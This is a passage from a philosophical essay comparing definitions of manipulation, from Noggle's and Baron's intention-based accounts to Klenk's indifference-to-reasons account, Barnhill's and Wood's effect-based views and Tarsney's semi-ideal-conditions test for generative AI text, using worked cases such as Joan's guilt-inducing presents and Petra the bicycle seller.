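The case does not show that people can manipulate without aiming to influence anyone. Joan may even have this aim consciously, if she hopes that the watch will prompt her nephew to call. She would then know what she wanted from him and fail to notice only that she was getting it through guilt. Baron's proposal could count this as manipulation without appealing to unconscious aims, because Joan wants something from her nephew and gives too little thought to how the present will affect him.

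A vague wish to be loved might not be enough for manipulation. In her workshop paper, Manne says that manipulative behaviour involves trying to get people to think, feel or act in fairly specific ways. She uses an example from Joel Rudinow, in which someone misdirects travellers bound for Pinsk and they end up in Minsk. We are less inclined to call this manipulation if he didn't care where they went than if he wanted them in Minsk. A hope that a particular nephew will call is specific enough.

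### Neal's good intentions

Manne goes further and claims that "people can even behave manipulatively despite consciously intending not to" (quoted in the encyclopedia). Her example is Neal, a character in a story by David Foster Wallace. Neal thinks he is a fraud because he does almost everything to make other people admire him. He hates this and tries to stop. He confesses to a psychoanalyst that he is a fraud, but even then he is trying to control what the analyst thinks of him.

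If Neal is manipulating the analyst, then people can manipulate others even when they consciously intend not to. Similarly, someone who has sincerely given up smoking may still deliberately light a cigarette at a party. Neal has resolved in general not to manipulate people, but on each particular occasion he wants to be admired, and he acts on that desire.

Unlike Joan, Neal is almost painfully aware of what he is doing, so his case tells us little about whether manipulators must be conscious of their aims. It counts against the idea that they must be committed to manipulating people, or must approve of it. But Neal certainly still aims to influence the analyst, and he may even intend to lead the analyst astray. He wants the analyst to think more highly of him than Neal believes he deserves, which is what Noggle's definition requires.

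Neal is a more awkward case for Baron. Her manipulator has too little concern about how she influences people, but Neal worries about it constantly. One possible answer is that he is worried about himself. He minds being a fraud, but he may still give hardly any thought to the analyst he is misleading, who is trying to understand him. People can also care about something without letting it guide what they do. Baron's condition survives if concern counts only when it affects how a person influences others, but then the condition is no longer purely about what the person feels.

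### Children and habitual manipulators

Noggle's encyclopedia entry points out that young children sometimes behave in ways that seem manipulative, although they are too young for the complicated intentions that some definitions require. A three-year-old might fall over in the garden, get up, see his grandmother at the window and begin to howl because he wants her to come out and pick him up. To have the intention in Noggle's 1996 definition, he would also have to want her to feel more sympathy than he thinks a fall deserves, and few three-year-olds have a view about how much that is.

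A newborn who cries from hunger gets adults to act at least as effectively as the three-year-old does, but nobody seriously calls a newborn manipulative. The obvious difference is that the three-year-old, unlike the newborn, seems to want his grandmother to do something. Young children are therefore evidence that manipulation doesn't require elaborate intentions and, if anything, some evidence that it does require a simple aim.

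Noggle writes that a theory would be counterintuitive if it implied that children can't act manipulatively. His old definition doesn't imply that. An eight-year-old who exaggerates a stomach ache to avoid school wants her parents to believe something she knows is false. The only children the definition can't count as manipulative are those too young to think about what other people should believe or feel, and older children who sincerely think they deserve all the attention they are demanding.

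The other group consists of people whose manipulativeness has become a habit or part of their personality. Noggle mentions borderline and antisocial personality disorders, which clinicians often describe in these terms, and the personality type that psychologists call Machiavellian. He quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who describes the manipulative behaviour of some patients as "an integral part of their interpersonal style". Noggle asks how intentional such behaviour is. He allows that a disorder may make someone less blameworthy, but doesn't think it makes their behaviour less manipulative.

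People can pursue aims by habit, without planning. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without thinking about it, but still brakes in order to stop. Likewise, a man who has always made his colleagues feel responsible for his moods may do it again without thinking, in order to get the easier shift. He is a counterexample to definitions that require deliberate calculation, such as Kligman and Culver's, but not to Baron's.

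The clinical examples also call for care. A patient who talks about self-harm may be trying to get the nurses to stay with her, or she may simply be in despair. Nurses who feel used may infer that aim from how her words affect them. If she has no such aim, they may be wrong to call her manipulative, so the fact that they call her this isn't enough to show that people can manipulate without such an aim.

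### Three ways to resist the example of Joan

As the encyclopedia notes, philosophers who think that manipulation requires a more conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. Perhaps she is a generous, lonely woman whose presents embarrass people. Her nephew may feel exactly as he would if she had planned it all, but the comparison with lying allows for that. The denial is convincing, though, only if Joan's presents have nothing to do with a wish to affect her relatives. If she chooses them because they make people feel guilty enough to visit, her behaviour doesn't look like an innocent mistake. Calling it innocent merely because she hasn't noticed her own motive assumes that manipulation requires awareness, which is the point in dispute.

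One can instead say that Joan does manipulate her relatives, but with an unconscious intention. Manne could agree, since her workshop paper allowed for intentions that people don't fully recognise in themselves. This reply would be a problem for Noggle, however, because he wanted people to be able to check their own intentions, and Joan could examine hers and find only affection.

The reply also becomes less plausible as the intention becomes more complicated. It is easy to believe that Joan unconsciously wants her nephew to visit, since people often want things without noticing, but it is harder to believe that she has unconsciously judged how much guilt he ought to feel and decided to make him feel more. Anyone who claims that she has this second intention needs more evidence than the fact that a definition requires it. The appeal to unconscious aims therefore supports Baron's account more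 than Noggle's.

The last reply is that Joan's behaviour is manipulative even though she doesn't manipulate anyone. In the same way, a stranger's manner can be threatening when he has made no threat, and appearances can be deceptive when nobody is deceiving anyone. Perhaps "manipulative" can likewise describe behaviour that resembles manipulation or has similar effects. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* also separates the adjective from the verb, but only because the verb implies success. That reason doesn't apply to Joan, whose relatives do feel guilty.

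Manne also says in that paper that an action can seem manipulative, or resemble a manipulative action, without being one. This comes closer to supporting the reply, and it would describe Joan well if she wanted nothing from her relatives. But if she wants their attention and gets it by making them feel guilty, her nephew could naturally complain that she manipulated him into visiting. Someone who calls her behavior manipulative but denies that she manipulated him has to explain what is missing. The only obvious candidate is conscious intention, so this reply also assumes that awareness is necessary.

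### Telling an unconscious aim from no aim

Klenk cites Baron and Manne as suggesting that "unintentional or at least unconscious manipulation is possible". Unintentional manipulation is different from unconscious manipulation. Klenk's own examples are people who sulk, charm or apply pressure because they are consumed by a need to get what they want, whether or not they are conscious of that need. They can be very good at this without planning anything. But they are still trying to get what they want, so they have an aim even when they are unaware of it.

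We can't learn from Joan's denial whether she has such an aim, because she would deny it either way. Her nephew's guilt is weak evidence, since an expensive present can embarrass someone without anybody wanting it to. Even if she is pleased when he turns up looking guilty, she may be welcoming something she never tried to bring about. If she later admits that she must have wanted him to feel bad, that is better evidence, but people sometimes accept an explanation of their own behaviour just because a friend suggested it.

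The best evidence would be how Joan's behaviour changes with circumstances. If she is trying to make people feel guilty, she should give the most expensive presents to the relatives who neglect her, and more modest ones once they start to visit. If her nephew cheerfully thanks her for the watch and feels no guilt, she should be disappointed and perhaps try something else, such as mentioning how quiet the house is. If she moves from presents to sighs and then to silence, and these have little in common except that they could make him feel guilty, it is hard to explain her behaviour without supposing that she wants him to.

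Other explanations could fit some of the same facts. Joan may be most generous to distant relatives because she hopes that kindness will bring them closer. She would then be aiming to influence them but not to make them feel guilty, and a warm telephone call from a nephew with a clear conscience would satisfy her completely. Or she may have no aim at all. Like Skinner's drift towards the hallway, her presents may have grown over the years because visits tended to follow the expensive ones. We could tell such a habit from an aim by looking at what happens when she no longer needs the visits, say because her nephew has moved in next door and comes round every day. If she was giving presents to get him to visit, she should soon lose her reason to give such expensive ones, whereas a habit would probably continue for a while.

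Suppose the evidence showed that Joan had no aim. She gives equally lavish presents to everyone, whether they visit or not, and never notices how anyone feels about the presents. Her nephew might still feel guilty and drive over, but saying that she had manipulated him would be about as strange as saying it of Janice's mother on the telephone. The habit that grew because visits followed is harder to classify, and some philosophers would call it manipulation because its effects explain why it developed. But most people who find Joan manipulative think she wants something from her relatives, just as Neal wants admiration and the three-year-old wants his grandmother. These examples are good evidence that manipulators need neither a plan nor awareness of what they are doing, but they don't show that someone can manipulate people without wanting anything from them.

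## Is manipulation influence that is indifferent to the target's reasons?

Baron says manipulators have too little concern for the other person as an agent, which could mean many things. Klenk says, more specifically, that they don't aim to help the target see reasons. Someone can lack this aim and still want the target to think well, if that is the quickest way to get the result they want.

In one of Klenk's examples, a politician makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents' angry reaction to win him votes. He seems to have manipulated his opponents. Yet anger is a reasonable response to such remarks, so he is not trying to make them feel anything they shouldn't. He therefore doesn't fit the view that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities, which *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes as the dominant view of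 manipulation, if there is one. Klenk explains the manipulation by the fact that the politician chose his words only for their effect.

### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk has changed the name and wording of his account. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), he argued that some software, such as the algorithms that choose posts for a social media feed, manipulates users because it does not intend its methods to reveal the users' reasons. On this account, software can manipulate without any bad intention.

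His 2021 article, *Online manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, gives a full definition. People act manipulatively if and only if:

- they aim to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method; and
- they disregard whether the method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk adds that such a person would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed the target's reasons, though they need not consciously think this. Someone can care whether the target has reasons and still be manipulative, as long as they don't care about revealing those reasons. For example, parents may know that a small child has good reasons to go to bed, but still pick whatever method gets her there fastest.

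The definition doesn't require concealment. Klenk borrows a case from Gorin in which Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and Adams keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks, without hiding his aim. Like Noggle's, the definition covers only acting manipulatively and leaves open what it is to be manipulated, so Adams would meet it even if Wilson refused every drink.

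In the draft *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls manipulation "negligent" influence, by which he means that the manipulator doesn't care whether a method helps the target assess the situation. The word is misleading for readers who know its legal sense, in which negligent people fail to notice a risk. Mike's guilt trip doesn't fit that sense, because he plans it in the car and is fully aware of what he is doing.

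The word "careless" caused similar trouble. In a blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk explains that it made people think of manipulators as lazy, when many of them scheme carefully and are careless only about whether they reveal reasons. He therefore switched to "indifferent". He now defines manipulation, there and in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), as influence that aims to be effective, where the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method.

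The change is one of substance as well as name. Suppose a fundraiser picks a heart-rending film because it brings in the most money, and is pleased to find that it is also informative. She doesn't entirely disregard whether the film reveals reasons to give, so her influence might not count as manipulation under the 2021 definition. It does count under the current one, because she didn't choose the film for being informative.

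### What it takes to reveal reasons

According to Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. Pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion can do this, as arguments can. When a passenger shouts a warning, the driver sees a reason to brake without having time to deliberate.

Klenk uses this point against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that an action is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. People often have good reasons for feelings they have never reflected on, and bringing those feelings out need not be manipulative.

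So Mike could tell Janice, in tears, that her mother is frightened and still be revealing a reason, because Janice might want to take her mother's fear into account. But the tenth time he says it, she learns nothing new, and the most likely explanation for the repetition is that it is wearing her down. Klenk can therefore say that Mike manipulates her on the unplanned weekend, even though Mike thinks the guilt is fair. The verdict would change if Mike kept repeating himself because he believed she had not yet understood, since he would then be trying, however clumsily, to show her a reason.

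### A salesperson's choice

In the draft, Klenk states his account as two conditions that people meet when they influence others without manipulating them. In plain words:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- Whatever method the influencer had chosen, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

In the formal definition, violating either condition is enough for manipulation, although Klenk sometimes writes as if a manipulator violates both.

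Suppose Petra sells bicycles and wants a customer to buy the more expensive of two models. She can accurately compare their brakes, weight and price for him, or she can flatter him with a story about a champion with exactly his build who bought the expensive one last week.

If she tells the story, she violates both conditions, because the story gives him no information about whether the bicycle is worth the money and she chose it anyway.

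If she gives him the comparison because she wants him to see what the extra money buys, she meets both. If the figures had meant nothing to him, she would have explained them differently or let him ride both bicycles, but she would not have considered a method that didn't help him understand the difference.

But Petra might also give him the comparison only because he is an engineer, and in her experience engineers buy when they see figures. With anyone else she would have told the story. She may now pass the first condition, though for purely commercial reasons. If the comparison had been uninformative, the engineer would have noticed and left, so she would have tried something else. She fails the second condition, because she might easily have chosen the story, which would have revealed nothing.

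Klenk added the second condition because of a similar problem. He imagines that you can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so under the first condition you could never count as manipulating him, but Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him. It is not clear that the second condition helps, because if proofs are your only method, any method you chose would reveal reasons. To count you as manipulating Spock, we have to ask what you would have done if he had been open to flattery.

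The current definition avoids these puzzles because it turns on what explains the choice. Even then, Petra does want the engineer to see reasons, as a means to a sale. The draft's answer is that manipulators never pursue revealing reasons as a final end. Taken literally, that is too strict, because an honest seller also gives information in order to sell. A more plausible requirement is that the seller wants the sale only if the customer can see why he should buy. Klenk similarly allows that we may want others to do something just because it is good for us, provided we want them to do it because they see their own reasons for it. The test for Petra is then whether she would rather lose a sale than make it with the story.

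Klenk applies a test of this kind to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. He asks whether the designers would have chosen the reminders even if they had revealed no reasons to be mindful. On his definition, the reminders are manipulative if the answer is "yes". The article has "no", which seems to be a mistake, since its own example is a designer who only wants people to use the app more.

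### The teacher whose explanation fails

The two conditions give the wrong result for some people who are merely unsuccessful. A mathematics teacher draws a diagram to show a pupil why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. He chose the diagram because he thought it would make the proof clear. She can't follow the proof, but she likes him and takes his word for it.

The teacher is obviously not manipulating her, since he would have chosen another diagram if he had known that this one would fail. But he violates the second condition, and so counts as a manipulator, because the diagram revealed no reasons to her. Read literally, the first condition also makes him a manipulator, because he chose a diagram that didn't reveal reasons.

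Klenk's explanation of "revealing" partly solves the problem. If a method reveals reasons whenever it makes people more likely to respond to them, a diagram that helps most pupils might qualify even though it didn't help this one. A good teacher whose diagram fails once would then not count as a manipulator, but a teacher whose diagrams confuse everybody still would, even though he is incompetent rather than manipulative.

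It is better to make the conditions depend on what the influencer believes. If the teacher had thought the diagram would not help the pupil see the proof, he would have chosen another, and he would have used only methods he expected to help. He therefore meets the revised conditions, while Petra still fails them with the engineer. The 2021 and 2024 definitions don't need this repair, because the teacher doesn't disregard whether he is revealing reasons, and he drew the diagram because he aimed to reveal them. The example therefore refutes the draft's wording but not the main idea.

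The repair undermines Klenk's hope that manipulation could be easier to detect using conditions about what would have happened than using conditions about intentions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have used if they had been trying to reveal reasons, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. But the incompetent teacher's diagrams are nothing like good explanations, while Petra gave the engineer exactly the comparison an honest seller would have given, so the test would wrongly suggest that the teacher is indifferent and Petra is not. The test can provide evidence about someone's motives, but the account still depends on what those motives are.

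### Manipulation and bullshit

Noggle compared manipulation with lying. Liars keep track of the truth because they want to lead people away from it, and Noggle's manipulator likewise needs a view about what the target ought to believe or feel. Klenk instead compares manipulation with what Frankfurt called bullshit. Bullshitters don't keep track of the truth, and Klenk's manipulator doesn't need such a view.

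The comparison with bullshit explains why someone can manipulate people with good arguments, since a bullshitter is still bullshitting when what he says happens to be true. Klenk also thinks that people can bullshit or manipulate in any setting. Lovers and bantering friends, for example, can manipulate each other even though nobody expects them to lay out reasons.

The analogy fails for liars, because Frankfurt's category excludes them and a definition of manipulation has to include many of them. Iago cares whether Othello sees the truth about Desdemona, since his plan depends on preventing it. Klenk's definition still covers him, because the aim of revealing reasons does not explain his hints. The definition includes both people who don't care about revealing reasons and people who are determined to hide them, so "indifference" is an imperfect name for it.

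Klenk can reply that even fraudsters rarely deceive for the sake of deceiving. They want money, and would presumably tell the truth if it paid better. They are indifferent in the sense that deception is only one possible method of getting it. So he can describe manipulation as a "super-category" of bullshit, although the category must then also contain many lies.

His example of fake news is less convincing. People often share false stories to show which group they belong to, and Klenk concludes that they choose the stories for this purpose and not to reveal reasons. They may well be indifferent to whether the stories are true. But if a man posts a story to show his friends which side he is on, and they conclude that he is on that side, the post has given them a good reason for a true belief. Whether he manipulates them depends on what he wants them to think, and the example is much better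 if he also wants them to believe the story.

### Truth and reasons

As the fake news example suggests, being indifferent to truth is different from being indifferent to reasons. Klenk describes a case in which someone produces a true belief by a bad method. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, but because of whom Bart trusts, he can only take in information that supports Donald Trump. Bart also loves donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and firmly believes that anyone associated with them should hold office, so Kelly appeals to that belief. Klenk supposes for the sake of argument that Biden is the better candidate and that there is ample evidence for this, but that Bart can't use any of it.

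Kelly cares about the truth and wants Bart to believe something that Kelly thinks is true and well supported, but he doesn't mind that Bart believes it because of donkeys. This looks like manipulation, and Klenk's definition seems to imply that it is, since Kelly chose the donkeys because nothing else would work. Klenk is unsure, and offers the case as a possible counterexample to Noggle, whose definition would count Kelly as a manipulator. But if Kelly is not manipulating Bart, the case is a problem for Klenk's definition too.

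In the opposite case, a doctor advises a patient with back pain to stay in bed. He takes her through the studies that convinced him, points out their weaknesses and answers her questions. She is persuaded, but two years later, better studies show that she should have kept moving. The doctor gave her a false belief, but he did it by showing her the best evidence he had, and nobody would say that he manipulated her.

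A person can therefore manipulate others while caring about truth, or cause a false belief without manipulating anyone. Truth is also the wrong standard for much of what manipulators do. Hansel sulks to make Gretel give his preference more weight, and a preference can't be true or false.

This may be why it is hard to find anyone who defines manipulation purely as influence that doesn't aim at truth. Dunstan comes close by extending Noggle's definition to bullshit, but keeps the original definition too. Klenk sometimes describes manipulation as indifference "to truth and inquiry", but his definition is about reasons. He sees related ideas in Mills and Gorin, who also write about reasons, and in Baron, who writes about respect for the other person.

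Manipulators could also be defined as people who don't care whether the result is reasonable for the target. Klenk rejects this definition because he thinks what matters is how people influence others. A marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating the people who walk past, even if he doesn't care about their goals. Kelly, by contrast, cares a lot about the result but very little about the method.

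### How much intention is left?

Klenk drops the intention to lead astray but keeps an aim to influence. Klenk writes in the 2021 article that manipulators use their methods intentionally, and the later versions still exclude accidents. For human manipulators, the account is therefore close to Baron's. On this account, Joan manipulates her nephew if she sends the watch to get him to visit and doesn't care whether it shows him any reason to come.

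Web design provides a case against requiring more than this. In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk describes automated A/B tests, in which software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and adopts the more effective one. A designer who vaguely wanted a "good" page may end up with one that exploits its visitors. Klenk points out that nobody had the nefarious intention that intentionalist theories require. But as Klenk notes elsewhere, people who run such tests do want to affect their visitors, and only the way it happens is unintended. The example therefore counts against requiring an intention to lead people astray, but not against requiring an aim to influence them.

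Klenk replaces aims entirely with functions. On this functional reading, an influence is manipulative if its function is to affect people and not to reveal reasons to them. For example, some websites make it easy to subscribe and exhausting to cancel, a design known as a "roach motel". Klenk says the design's function is to lock users in, and it can have this function even if no individual or group intended it. He would also call a button that offers the next video manipulative if its function is only to keep people watching.

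Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarise a similar proposal by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, who argue that manipulation by systems that maximise users' engagement is an emergent phenomenon, more like collective action than like one person acting on an intention.

The account is fully non-intentional only if the functions it relies on don't come from anyone's intentions. Klenk says that simple artefacts can have goals because of their "use plan", but a use plan is presumably somebody's plan. Similarly, if a cancellation page has the function of trapping customers because a manager wanted it to, there was an intention. But the page could also have this function because pages that trapped customers survived and others didn't, in which case there need not have been an intention.

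In *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, Nys and Engelen (2022) write about websites and apps that companies design to make money. They hold, however, that there is "no manipulation without intention". For example, people who yawn involuntarily make others yawn without manipulating them. For Nys and Engelen, a manipulator must intend to influence people towards the manipulator's own ends.

But Nys and Engelen also locate much of the fault in indifference. The makers of a fitness app may be glad that it helps people keep their resolutions, but only because this is good for business. Nys and Engelen think such companies are indifferent to their users' autonomy even when they promote it. They think this is consistent with their emphasis on intention, because people who are mainly trying to make money will tend to neglect their users' autonomy. They therefore agree with Klenk about many companies,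 although their view concerns autonomy and his concerns reasons. They disagree with him about influences that have a function nobody intended.

### Is the account too broad?

Klenk's definition may wrongly count many people as manipulators, because people often try to influence each other without thinking about reasons. For example, an applicant wears a suit to a job interview because suits make a good impression, a man flirts because it might get him a date, and advertisers choose the photograph that sells the most shoes.

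The applicant is an especially awkward case for him, because his own *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* gives dressing up for an interview as an example of influence that doesn't look like manipulation. Yet most applicants choose the suit because it works. He could reply that the suit reveals a reason to hire them, since it shows that they take the job seriously and know how to behave. That may be true, but few applicants wear it for that reason, and under the definition, what matters is why they chose it. Similarly, flirting can show someone that you like them, which they may well want to know. The definition allows flirting that is meant to show this, but counts it as manipulation if you have merely found that a certain smile gets results.

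The same warning picture on a cigarette packet may or may not be manipulative, depending on how a health ministry chose it. Many smokers know the risks but don't give them enough weight, and a photograph of a diseased lung might help them do so. If the ministry chose the photograph for that reason, it is not manipulating anyone. If it tested forty photographs and printed the one that reduced sales the most, without asking why that one worked, then by Klenk's definition it is manipulating smokers.

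Honest advertising can also count as manipulative. To avoid manipulating people, Klenk's marketer must care whether his poster shows them reasons to take the medicine, though he need not care about every reader's goals. If he would have used a picture of a laughing family had it sold more, his poster is manipulative even though it is accurate.

Klenk accepts much of this. He says his account invites us to see very many economic transactions as manipulative, because sellers don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons. He doesn't think this is a serious problem, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. In the draft, he adds that people either manipulate or don't, but that how bad it is depends on the setting. Lovers may manipulate each other harmlessly. Parents may manipulate toddlers, but should do so less as the children become better able to respond to reasons.

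This answers the objection that wearing a suit isn't wrong, but not the objection that it isn't manipulation. Klenk himself criticises rival definitions for including too much, and he admits that his own would be unhelpful if it made every generative AI system manipulative. His better defence is that influence often has mixed motives. An applicant who would have felt dishonest wearing a borrowed military medal, however well it worked, is not completely indifferent to what the interviewer infers from her clothes. This defence would clear many ordinary people of manipulation, but not the ministry or the shoe advertisers.

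Threats raise a different problem of breadth. Mark threatens to hurt himself because this gives Carola a powerful reason to eat his lunch, and he makes sure she knows about the threat. If revealing reasons as a means to an end is enough to avoid being manipulative, then Mark is not a manipulator, and Klenk loses one of his best examples against Noggle. If it isn't enough, Mark is a manipulator, but so is a mugger who shows his victim a gun. Klenk could reply that threats create new reasons instead of revealing existing ones. But an offer to pay someone fifty euros for mowing the lawn also creates a new reason, and it is neither manipulation nor coercion.

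In the 2021 article, Klenk accepts that the mugger may be a manipulator and suggests that coercion could be a form of manipulation, with force and a loss of agency added. In the draft, he instead contrasts the two, arguing that coercers rely on there being good reasons to comply. The first position is more consistent with his verdict on Mark, but it gives up the idea that manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion.

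### Good arguments for the wrong motive

A barrister wants her client acquitted. She gives the jury sound arguments because she thinks they will work, and she would have used bad ones if they had been more likely to succeed. By Klenk's definition, she is manipulating the jury. Yet the jurors have little to complain about, since they heard good reasons, understood them and acted on them.

Klenk considers a political trickster who discovers that voters have become rational and well informed, and so switches to rational argument. Klenk reports "a lingering sense" that the trickster would still be acting manipulatively, because he cares only about whether his tactics work. Gorin's example of James, who gives his cousin Jacques good arguments against God's existence so that Jacques will kill himself, seems to support Klenk. But James wants his cousin dead, and the trickster has a history of tricks.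 The barrister is just as indifferent, but she has a respectable aim and no such history, and the sense of manipulation is much weaker in her case. This suggests that people may be reacting to the influencer's aim or character rather than to the indifference itself.

Being ready to manipulate is also different from manipulating. Someone who would steal a bicycle if it were unlocked has not stolen it while it is locked. Similarly, one could say that the barrister is a potential manipulator who is, in this case, persuading people. Klenk can't easily say this, because his definition depends on why she chose her method, and she chose it for the same reason she would have chosen a trick.

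The functional reading might help. Courts have rules about evidence and let each side answer the other, partly so that juries can see the relevant reasons. Arguing in court could therefore have the function of revealing reasons, even when an individual barrister only wants to win. But Klenk would then judge the barrister's motives one way and the practice another, and would have to decide which judgment settles whether she is manipulating the jury.

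### Which reasons count?

Klenk acknowledges that "revealing reasons" needs more explanation, and suggests that philosophical work on evidence and good deliberation could provide it. The explanation greatly affects which cases count as manipulation. For example, Bart sincerely believes that anyone associated with donkeys should hold office. If his reasons are whatever counts in favour of a choice by his own standards, then Kelly has shown him a reason to vote for Biden. On this view, it would be hard to manipulate people by exploiting their silliest beliefs, though manipulators often do this.

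If instead only real reasons count, Bart has no reason to care about donkeys, and Kelly, who knows this, is a manipulator. But Noggle's sincere racist tries to make his audience afraid because he thinks they ought to be, so he is trying to show them what he takes to be a reason. If trying is enough, he is not manipulating them, and Klenk's account has the same counterintuitive result as Noggle's.

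Klenk could avoid this by requiring people to aim to reveal considerations that really are reasons. The doctor with the outdated studies might still meet this requirement, because misleading evidence can be a good reason to believe something at the time. The racist would not meet it, but neither would a teacher who presents an invalid proof that he believes is sound. He has only mistaken the proof for a reason, and he is no more a manipulator than the teacher with the confusing diagram.

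## Can manipulation be defined by the influence alone?

We can't apply Klenk's definition to Mike without knowing why he kept telling Janice that her mother was frightened, or Noggle's without knowing how much guilt he thought she ought to feel. Janice may know neither, but she knows that she felt terrible all weekend and gave up her holiday, whatever her father had in mind. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation by what the influence does to the target and leave out the manipulator's state of mind.

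### Barnhill's ideals and interests

In her draft, Barnhill adapted Noggle's definition but still required the influence to be intentional and judged the result by the manipulator's ideals. Neither requirement appears in the definition she published in 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Under that definition, manipulating someone means directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them in a way that is typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in her self-interest in the present situation.

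Barnhill takes no stand on whether manipulation can be unintentional and thinks the answer "depends upon who you ask", according to Gerald Harrison's review of the collection containing her chapter. She also thinks that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently when it comes to whose ideals count. Her definition is perhaps best read as the part of the word's meaning that different speakers share, to which some would add a requirement of intention.

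The word "directly" excludes some ways of impairing a person's thinking. In one of the draft's cases, Mike secretly gives Janice ecstasy, which makes her so agreeable that she cancels her trip. Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation, because drugs don't target psychological processes directly enough. But she counts baking cookies to sell a house as manipulation, and admits that she can't say precisely why the smell works more directly than a drug.

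She added the clause about self-interest because of a hypothetical case. An adviser tells a president that some tough-looking policies, including an invasion, will get him re-elected, and the president adopts them for that reason. The president falls short of the ideals for emotion because he feels too little guilt and too much self-interest, but the adviser seems only to have told him where his interests lie. The guilt trip has the opposite effect, since Janice feels too much guilt and neglects her own interests.

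Barnhill can't define manipulation as harmful, because sometimes it helps people. For example, a nurse gets a stubborn heart patient to take his medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill thinks the nurse has manipulated him, even though the medicine is good for him. The word "typically" in Barnhill's definition is meant to cover such cases, since being swayed like this usually isn't in people's interest, even if it helps them once.

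Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, objects that manipulation can serve both a person's real interests and the aims she already has. For example, a nudge might stop someone who already wants to live carbon-neutrally from booking a transatlantic flight. This isn't a clear counterexample, since Barnhill asks whether that way of falling short is usually bad for people, not whether this flight would have been bad for her. But the answer depends on how we describe the way of falling short. The patient both gave in to flirtation, which is often unwise, and did what a nurse recommended, which is usually sensible.

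If Janice's guilt was excessive by an objective standard, Barnhill's 2014 definition implies that Mike manipulated her on both weekends. But suppose Janice had asked her mother whether she was worried, and her mother had truthfully said yes. If Janice then felt the same excessive guilt and cancelled, her mother would have influenced her directly and for the worse. The definition would therefore imply that her mother manipulated her too, even though she only answered a question.

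### Wood's missing manipulator

Allen Wood's chapter in the same collection starts from the victim's freedom. As Harrison explains it, people are coerced when they have no choice, or no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is subtler because it makes alternatives less attractive without removing them. Neither requires an agent. If a tree falls on me, I am as unable to move as I would be if somebody had pushed it. Wood therefore thinks manipulation can occur without a manipulator, and that markets and advertising manipulate people in this way.

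Suppose supermarkets once put sweets in various places. Those that happened to put them beside the tills, within a toddler's reach, made more money, and other shops copied their layout without asking why it worked. A tired father now gives in to his screaming daughter and buys her chocolate he thinks she shouldn't have. On Wood's view, whether anybody planned this makes no difference to the father's freedom.

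Marcia Baron objects that coercion without a coercer is more naturally called force. Harrison adds that a barking dog may make me cross the road as effectively as a threatening man, but only the man wrongs me and injures my dignity. This is a good reason to think being manipulated by a person is worse. It doesn't show that only people can manipulate, since whether something is manipulation and what makes it wrong are separate questions. Baron's point about words is also harder to apply to manipulation, since plenty of people would say the supermarket's layout manipulates parents without supposing that anyone planned it.

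The larger difficulty is that almost any change in circumstances makes some option less attractive. If frost ruins the coffee harvest and the price doubles, many people will switch to tea. They have lost something, but they are responding sensibly to a higher price, and neither the frost nor the market has manipulated them. Wood also connects manipulation with subverting people's freedom and rational capacities, which the frost leaves intact. His view must rely on that connection to distinguish the sweets example from the coffee example, so we need to know when an influence subverts someone's capacities.

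### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a test that people could in principle carry out. He wants a stricter standard for text from language models than we apply to each other, and he isn't trying to capture the ordinary concept of manipulation. But nothing in his definition is specific to machines, so we can apply it to people too.

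A statement, which can be of any length, is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the listener's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. She is in such conditions if:

- she has been presented with all the available information relevant to the choice, where "available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet; and
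- she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

These conditions are only semi-ideal because they fall short of the perfect ones that philosophers often imagine. Janice gets the publicly available information, not every relevant fact. Her time is limited, and she may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. Tarsney chose these conditions because researchers can put people in something close to them and ask what they think, but can't observe what a perfectly rational Janice would do.

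"Endorse" means that, from this better position, she would consider the behaviour appropriate for her actual situation, even if she would not behave that way in the better position. For example, someone who has seen all the information has no reason to look for more, but she can still think that her less informed self should.

Tarsney measures distance between choices by ranking them. If Janice would have gone to Brazil without anyone's influence, a statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something she would rank below going under semi-ideal conditions. He defines deception in a parallel way, using beliefs instead of choices, and there the distance can be a number. Suppose she thinks the trip has a 50 per cent chance of going smoothly, but would put it at 60 per cent under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that tends to lower her estimate to 40 per cent is deceptive, and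 so is one that tends to raise it to 90 per cent, because both are further from 60 than 50 is.

Tarsney's standard is what the listener herself would endorse, not what is good for her. He thinks an objective standard would allow, and perhaps require, speakers to deceive people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating the short-term health benefits of exercise. He doesn't require the influence to be hidden, since advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. He also doesn't use bypassing the listener's deliberation as the test, since a speaker may be so trustworthy that people do well to take her advice without thinking about it.

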